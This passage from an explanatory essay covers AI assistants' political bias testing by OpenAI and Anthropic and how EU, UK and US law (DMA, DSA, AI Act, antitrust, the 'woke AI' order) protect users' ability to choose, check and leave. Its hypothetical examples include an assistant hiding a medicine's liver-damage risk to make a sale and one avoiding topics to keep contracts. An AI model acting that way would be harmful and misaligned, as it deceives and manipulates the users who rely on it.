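There is also reason to doubt a Claude model's grades of Claude, especially because models tend to favour their own makers. Anthropic checked this by having GPT-5 grade some of the answers, and the two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But both models could be wrong in the same way about where the political middle lies. Some of their disagreements came from flaws in the definition of fairness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes GPT-5 passing pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do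 what the user had asked.

Both companies present this work as a commitment to users' autonomy. OpenAI promises that ChatGPT will be objective by default, "with the user in control". Anthropic wants Claude to help people form their own judgements, avoid offering unsolicited political opinions, and describe each side in terms that side would accept. One of the traits Anthropic has trained into Claude since early 2024 goes further, describing Claude's role as "to inform, not to guide personal development or challenge existing beliefs". If Claude followed this strictly, it might not challenge Claire's racist beliefs unless she asked about them, although Anthropic also requires Claude to be accurate.

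Balanced answers are only part of epistemic independence. OpenAI's test excludes web search because separate systems find and select the sources, so it doesn't cover the stage at which Reddit nearly disappeared from ChatGPT's citations.

### What outsiders can repeat

Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* contains the requests and grading instructions for its test, so outsiders can run it on a newer model, use a different grader or add topics from another country. They may not get exactly the same numbers, since Anthropic warns that results can vary between runs by more than its margins of error. They also can't repeat the original test on a model that its maker has withdrawn. The requests cover single questions, mostly about American politics, so outsiders would have to write new ones to study long conversations or medical advice.

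OpenAI has published its grading criteria and some sample questions, but not the full set. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* reports that the company doesn't say exactly who wrote the questions. Outsiders can build a similar test but can't check OpenAI's scores.

OpenAI ran its political bias grader on a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. Outsiders have little chance of checking this figure because only OpenAI has the conversations. The estimate still allows up to 100,000 biased answers in every billion, and it covers all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one response in 100 were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI hasn't published the share of responses that are about politics.

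## What can law and regulators do?

Regulators can demand records that outside auditors never see, and they can order a company to change its practices. But lawmakers wrote most of the relevant rules for search engines, app stores and advertising, and as of December 2026 those rules only partly cover assistants. The rules below protect users' independence indirectly, by protecting their ability to choose sources, check answers or stop using an assistant. None of them requires an assistant to give everyone complete or balanced answers.

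Much of the relevant regulation comes from two EU laws. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how "gatekeepers", a handful of very large companies, may treat competitors and customers. The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with illegal content and wider social risks on large online services.

| Remedy | Ability it protects | Main rules | Reach in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Choosing sources | DMA, Article 6(5) | Google Search, but no standalone assistant |
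| Limits on defaults, help for competitors | Leaving | *United States v. Google*; DMA | Google's contracts for Gemini; EU changes to Android due in July 2027 |
| Disclosure | Checking | Advertising law; EU AI Act | Assistants of any size |
| Risk assessment and data access | Checking, through researchers | DSA, Articles 34, 35 and 40 | ChatGPT, with duties due by January 2027 |
| Publishers' control | Choosing and checking | UK requirement on Google | AI summaries in UK search results |

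### Equal treatment

Article 6(5) of the EU's Digital Markets Act bars large platforms designated as "gatekeepers" from giving their own services preference in rankings over similar ones from other companies. This helps users choose their sources, because they are unlikely to find a comparison site that Google has put on page four. The rule is also easier to enforce than the competition law applied in the Google Shopping case, because the European Commission has to show only unequal treatment, not that the conduct could harm competition.

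Google responded to the 2017 Shopping decision by letting other comparison services bid for places in its shopping box. Competitors complained that winning a place cost them most of their profit. The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) found that Google Search still favoured Google's own services for comparison shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, translation, sports results and games.

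*Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) describes the Commission's test, which has three conditions: Google offers a service separate from search itself, other companies offer similar services that also appear in the results, and Google treats its own better. A box on the results page can count as a separate service if people can compare offers and start a purchase in it, or if Google fills it from a pre-selected pool, such as licensed sports data, instead of searching the whole web.

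The decision makes no finding about AI summaries, but Rijo points out that its reasoning about licensed data could apply to anything built mainly on such data. If Google based its summaries mostly on content licensed from publishers, the summaries might count as a separate Google service.

The fine was €460 million, or 0.13% of the turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet, for a breach lasting 28 months. Favouritism would have been profitable despite the fine if it had added more than about 0.06% of a year's turnover to annual profit. The threat of further penalties matters more than the fine. *Google is facing a $1 billion fine over Play Store and Search* (Rao, 2026) reports that Google had 60 days to comply or risk periodic payments of up to 5% of its global revenue. Google objected that its earlier attempts to comply had reduced bookings and cost European countries tourism income.

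Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act doesn't yet apply to ChatGPT, Claude or the standalone Gemini app, because the Act covers only listed kinds of service and generative AI isn't one of them. "Virtual assistants" are listed, but *Regulating artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Hausfeld, reports an argument that this category means products like Alexa, which give access to other services or control devices, whereas a chatbot mainly writes its own answers. That argument gets weaker as assistants start booking taxis and buying things.

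The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (April 2026) concluded that the Digital Markets Act (DMA) didn't need amending, but the Commission promised to consider whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants under it. The Commission could also treat ChatGPT as a search engine under the DMA, as it already does under the Digital Services Act (DSA). In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think the DSA decision means a gatekeeper designation is no longer far-fetched, though the DMA's test is harder to meet.

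If the DMA did reach assistants, an owner couldn't avoid it by arguing that one answer isn't a ranking, because the law's definition of ranking applies even when a service presents only one result. Proving favouritism would still require comparisons like the paired-prompt audit.

The best evidence that rules against companies favouring their own products change behaviour is Waldfogel's finding that Amazon's products lost about ten places of their advantage in search rankings soon after the EU named Amazon a gatekeeper. Evidence that users gain is weaker, since Farronato and colleagues estimated that ending the favouritism would leave shoppers very slightly worse off in the short run. Article 6(5) of the EU's Digital Markets Act also covers only favouritism towards a company's own services. It would not apply to an assistant that left out a warning common to every migraine medicine, because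 the omission treats all the manufacturers equally.

### Defaults and competitors

Ruth can leave an assistant more easily if she has tried another one, and a default makes her less likely to try one. In *United States v. Google*, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default. In September 2025, his remedies banned exclusive contracts for both search and the Gemini app. Google may still pay for default placement, but a later ruling limited such contracts to one year.

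Mehta also ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but declined to make it offer a choice screen, which asks people to pick from a list of services. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department did so in February.

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, reports a field experiment that supports some of this caution. In a representative sample of Americans who used search engines on desktop computers, making Google users actively choose between search engines raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points. Most people evidently stayed with Google for reasons other than the extra click needed to switch.

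Researchers paid some people to use Bing for two weeks. A third of those who accepted wanted to keep it afterwards, because they found it better than they had expected. So some people had stayed with Google because they hadn't tried Bing. People who accept money to try Bing may be more open to it than people who refuse, so the one-third figure can't be applied to everyone. When the researchers changed people's default to Bing, many never changed it back, apparently because they weren't paying attention.

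European experience with choice screens looks similar. The Commission's review reports that use of smaller browsers has surged. But according to PPC Land, a University of Antwerp analysis from July 2026 found that the DMA's remedies had moved about six million EU users to Firefox, while Google kept roughly 90% of the search market. Six million is a little over 1% of the EU's population. Firefox normally uses Google as its default search engine, so someone can switch browsers and still reach information through Google.

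For assistants, a trial period might therefore do more than a menu. A phone could switch to a different assistant each month until its owner chose one. This would annoy some people, and nobody has tested it.

A competing assistant also has to work properly on the user's phone. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) announced that people will be able to start other companies' assistants by voice and have them act inside apps, as Gemini can. Users won't see the changes until July 2027. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises the final guidance for making five of the features subject to a certification scheme that Google runs, which gives Google back some of its discretion.

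The European Commission has also told Google how to share search data with other search engines, including chatbots that search the web. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google's first offer had attracted no meaningful interest, partly because it removed 90% to 100% of unique queries. Under the new terms, Google must share what people searched for, saw and clicked, starting in January 2027.

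Privacy rules limit what competitors will learn from Google's search data. Google must remove queries with rare terms, and each person in the data must be in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. These rules protect someone who searches for a full name or a bank account number, but they may also remove some searches about unusual drugs and side effects, which are probably the kind a small search engine needs the most help with.

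Recipients may not use the data to train general-purpose AI models or to copy Google's results systematically. The ban on copying helps to preserve independent checks. People can click only on what Google showed them, so a competitor that relied heavily on their clicks could leave out some of what Google left out. Allcott and colleagues estimated that giving Microsoft Google's click and query data would have little effect on Bing's market share.

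Users who switch assistants also need to take their history with them. EU data protection law gives people a right to transfer data they have given a company, which would cover what Ruth has told her assistant about her health. It doesn't clearly cover what the assistant has inferred about her, such as that she is anxious about tablets, though she might not want to transfer that.

### Disclosure

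Advertising law in the EU and the United States requires companies to make clear when somebody has paid for a message. The EU also specifically bans search results that hide payment for a higher position. These rules apply to assistants of any size, and they help users check an answer by showing who might gain from it.

Rules that require labels on paid content work best when the payment is for a particular message. If an assistant just brought up shopping more often because those conversations earned more, it would be hard to know which sentence needed a label.

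Even a correct label may not help much, since labels and a warning made no reliable difference in the book-choice experiment.

Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has also required companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This protects people from mistaking a chatbot for a person, but it does little about slant. Showing people the model's instructions protected them much better in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but the Act doesn't require companies to do that.

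Article 5 of the AI Act goes further and bans some kinds of manipulation. The ban covers techniques that work below people's awareness or are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. It applies only when they seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a choice the person wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

An assistant that hid a risk of liver damage to sell Ruth a medicine might meet all these conditions, but one that talked her into a dull novel almost certainly wouldn't, because the harm is too small. Without internal records, a regulator would also struggle to show that an omission was purposeful. The ban therefore suits a few extreme cases better than a slight bias across millions of answers.

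### Risk assessments and researchers' access

The EU's Digital Services Act could let outsiders see some of what the companies' own tests leave out. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). This status applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and brings extra duties. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet them, so there is no evidence yet of how they affect ChatGPT.

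Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess risks, including those to elections, public health and fundamental rights, and Article 35 requires it to reduce them. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that Article 34 expressly covers media pluralism, and argue that OpenAI should therefore examine how ChatGPT's choice of citations affects publishers. Such an assessment might have covered the week when Reddit nearly disappeared from ChatGPT's sources.

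The company still writes its own assessment, although an independent auditor must review its compliance. Article 40 is more useful for checking the assessment because it gives vetted researchers a right to request internal data on these risks. For instance, they could ask what share of ChatGPT's answers concern politics, which would make OpenAI's estimate of political bias much easier to interpret. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

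Researchers without vetted status can get only publicly accessible data. That helps them study a social network, where posts are public, but conversations with an assistant are mostly private. Companies can also ask regulators to narrow a vetted researcher's request if it would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

The designation may not cover all of ChatGPT. The 159.1 million Europeans who use its search function every month are only some of its users there. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the decision as covering the part that retrieves information but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may also have to assess the chat function as a "related system". If Stan is right, the rules could cover an answer about Ruth's tablets when ChatGPT searches the web but not when it answers without searching, and Ruth might not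 notice which it had done.

The DSA's record with older services is mixed. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, who considers the Act's data access helpful but imperfect. It is still somewhat unclear whether the rules have improved anything, though the Commission points to greater transparency and more ways to avoid personalised advertising.

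OpenAI will also have to publish a searchable record of the adverts it shows in Europe. Researchers could then see which drug companies advertised, but not whether the answers near those adverts changed.

### Protecting the sources

All these remedies depend on someone other than the assistant's owner still publishing. In the United States, Judge Mehta refused in September 2025 to give publishers a way to keep their work out of Google's AI products. Because no publisher had testified, he ruled that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it" (quoted in Radsch, 2026, *No Cure Without Evidence?*).

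Radsch, who works at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, argues that this evidence now exists. A new paper by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen found that AI summaries cut clicks to publishers by 40%, while people noticed no improvement in search quality or in how easily they found information. This is more useful than a measure of traffic alone because it also considers what users gained. But people's impressions of quality don't show whether their answers were more accurate.

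Britain has gone furthest. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that in June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) required Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI summaries in its UK search results. The CMA wants to give publishers more bargaining power. In January it had also proposed requiring Google to rank results fairly, including in its AI features. Unlike Article 6(5), a fair-ranking rule could help an independent newspaper that Google doesn't compete with. But these measures rest on the CMA's 2025 designation of Google, which left out the Gemini assistant.

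The Commission is considering similar questions. Over the summer, it asked publishers whether Google's existing opt-out was good enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). In October, five French publisher groups added evidence from the July launch of AI summaries in France (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

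Letting sources opt out of AI summaries can protect them but also make the answers worse. The newspaper that covered the lawsuit over Ruth's medicine has a reason to withdraw, because it needs her to visit its site, while the manufacturer has every reason to stay in. If many newspapers withdraw, summaries may rely more on companies, campaigners and governments that are happy to be quoted without payment, much as state media already fill gaps in training data. Ruth would be better protected if the summary included a note that some relevant news reports couldn't be used, with links to them.

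Payment could keep the newspaper in business while its reporting still appears in the summary. But a newspaper that depended on Google's money might hesitate to investigate Google, so it matters whether the law sets the terms or Google can end the deal at any time.

### Who decides what is neutral?

Opponents of neutrality rules argue that nobody can say what a neutral answer is. This is a serious objection to any law that requires political balance, because people disagree about where the middle is, and an official standard would put one group's view into law.

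The objection that regulators would have to decide the right answer is much weaker against rules requiring equal treatment of products. To apply Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act, the Commission needs to show that Google judged its own site by an easier standard, which it can do without knowing the correct order of comparison sites. Rules on defaults and data access don't require a view on the right answer either.

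Free speech protections are another obstacle to neutrality rules in the United States. In 2014, a federal court in New York dismissed a lawsuit by pro-democracy activists who accused the Chinese search engine Baidu of hiding their work from American users. The judge treated Baidu's choice of results as protected editorial judgement, like a newspaper's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that a state can't interfere with private companies' speech to create what it considers a better ideological balance.

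Courts haven't settled whether free-speech protection covers text that a model writes. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Full protection would make it hard to regulate even a government's or advertiser's secret influence over an assistant, while no protection would let officials punish answers they disliked. Rules about contracts, payments and researchers' access raise fewer of these problems because they don't control the wording of answers.

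Small firms may also be unable to afford compliance, which would protect the largest gateways from competition. The DMA and the stricter part of the DSA avoid this by applying only to very large companies, and the Commission says that the DMA imposes no compliance costs on anyone else. Both this claim and Google's complaint about lost hotel bookings could be true, because the complaint concerns losses to businesses that had gained from Google's favoured features, not compliance costs.

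To receive Google's search data, a competitor needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, and either two years of operation there or more than €50 million in investment. It must also pass an independent audit before it gets the data and every year afterward. These conditions make sense for sensitive data, but a public library or group of hospitals that wanted to build an independent health search service from scratch probably couldn't meet them.

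### The American order on "woke AI"

Governments may also use neutrality rules to impose their own slant. China does so openly by requiring AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Donald Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, is harder to judge because much of it is reasonable.

The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must be truthful, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

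The order's defenders have good arguments. A government is entitled to set standards for what it buys, and the order says the government should be hesitant to regulate AI models in the private market. The order also addresses a real problem. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and America's founders, and people in both parties saw a leftward slant in most of the models that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall tested. Finally, the order forbids only deliberate slant, so a company wouldn't violate it just because its training data leaned one way.

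The order also lets companies comply partly by disclosing their models' instructions, specifications and evaluations. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 relies heavily on these documents and calls for a way for users to report bad answers. Users would benefit more from seeing the instructions during a conversation than from having them disclosed in a procurement file.

But the order names only one side's dogmas. It describes DEI as including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as well as the distortion of facts. Suppose a federal employee asks an assistant whether American employers discriminate by race. An accurate answer would mention the experiments with matched CVs. The first principle requires the assistant to report that evidence, but an official could object under the second that the assistant was promoting a forbidden concept. A company with a large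 contract at stake might prefer an assistant that avoided the subject.

The effect could extend beyond government offices, because companies often sell versions of the same model to everyone. If they adjusted that model to keep federal contracts, Ruth's assistant could change too. This would be a mild form of intermediary capture, through purchasing instead of bribery or censorship. There is no clear evidence that this has happened. OpenAI and Anthropic published their political tests a few months after the order, but they also had commercial reasons to show their products were fair.

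Officials have also tried to use ordinary consumer law in this way. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded explanations from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta over reports that chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested such answers might deceive consumers. Such a ranking is largely opinion, so a deception law gives an official wide discretion to pursue companies over answers that criticise an ally.

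One way to test a neutrality rule is to imagine the other party enforcing it. Neither party would have much to fear from the other enforcing the order's requirement to acknowledge uncertainty. But if a future Democratic president replaced "DEI" with "climate denial" and listed doubts about the cost of wind power as an example, many of the order's defenders would rightly object. The order would pass this test more easily if it dropped the list of ideas and kept the duties to be truthful and to disclose instructions.
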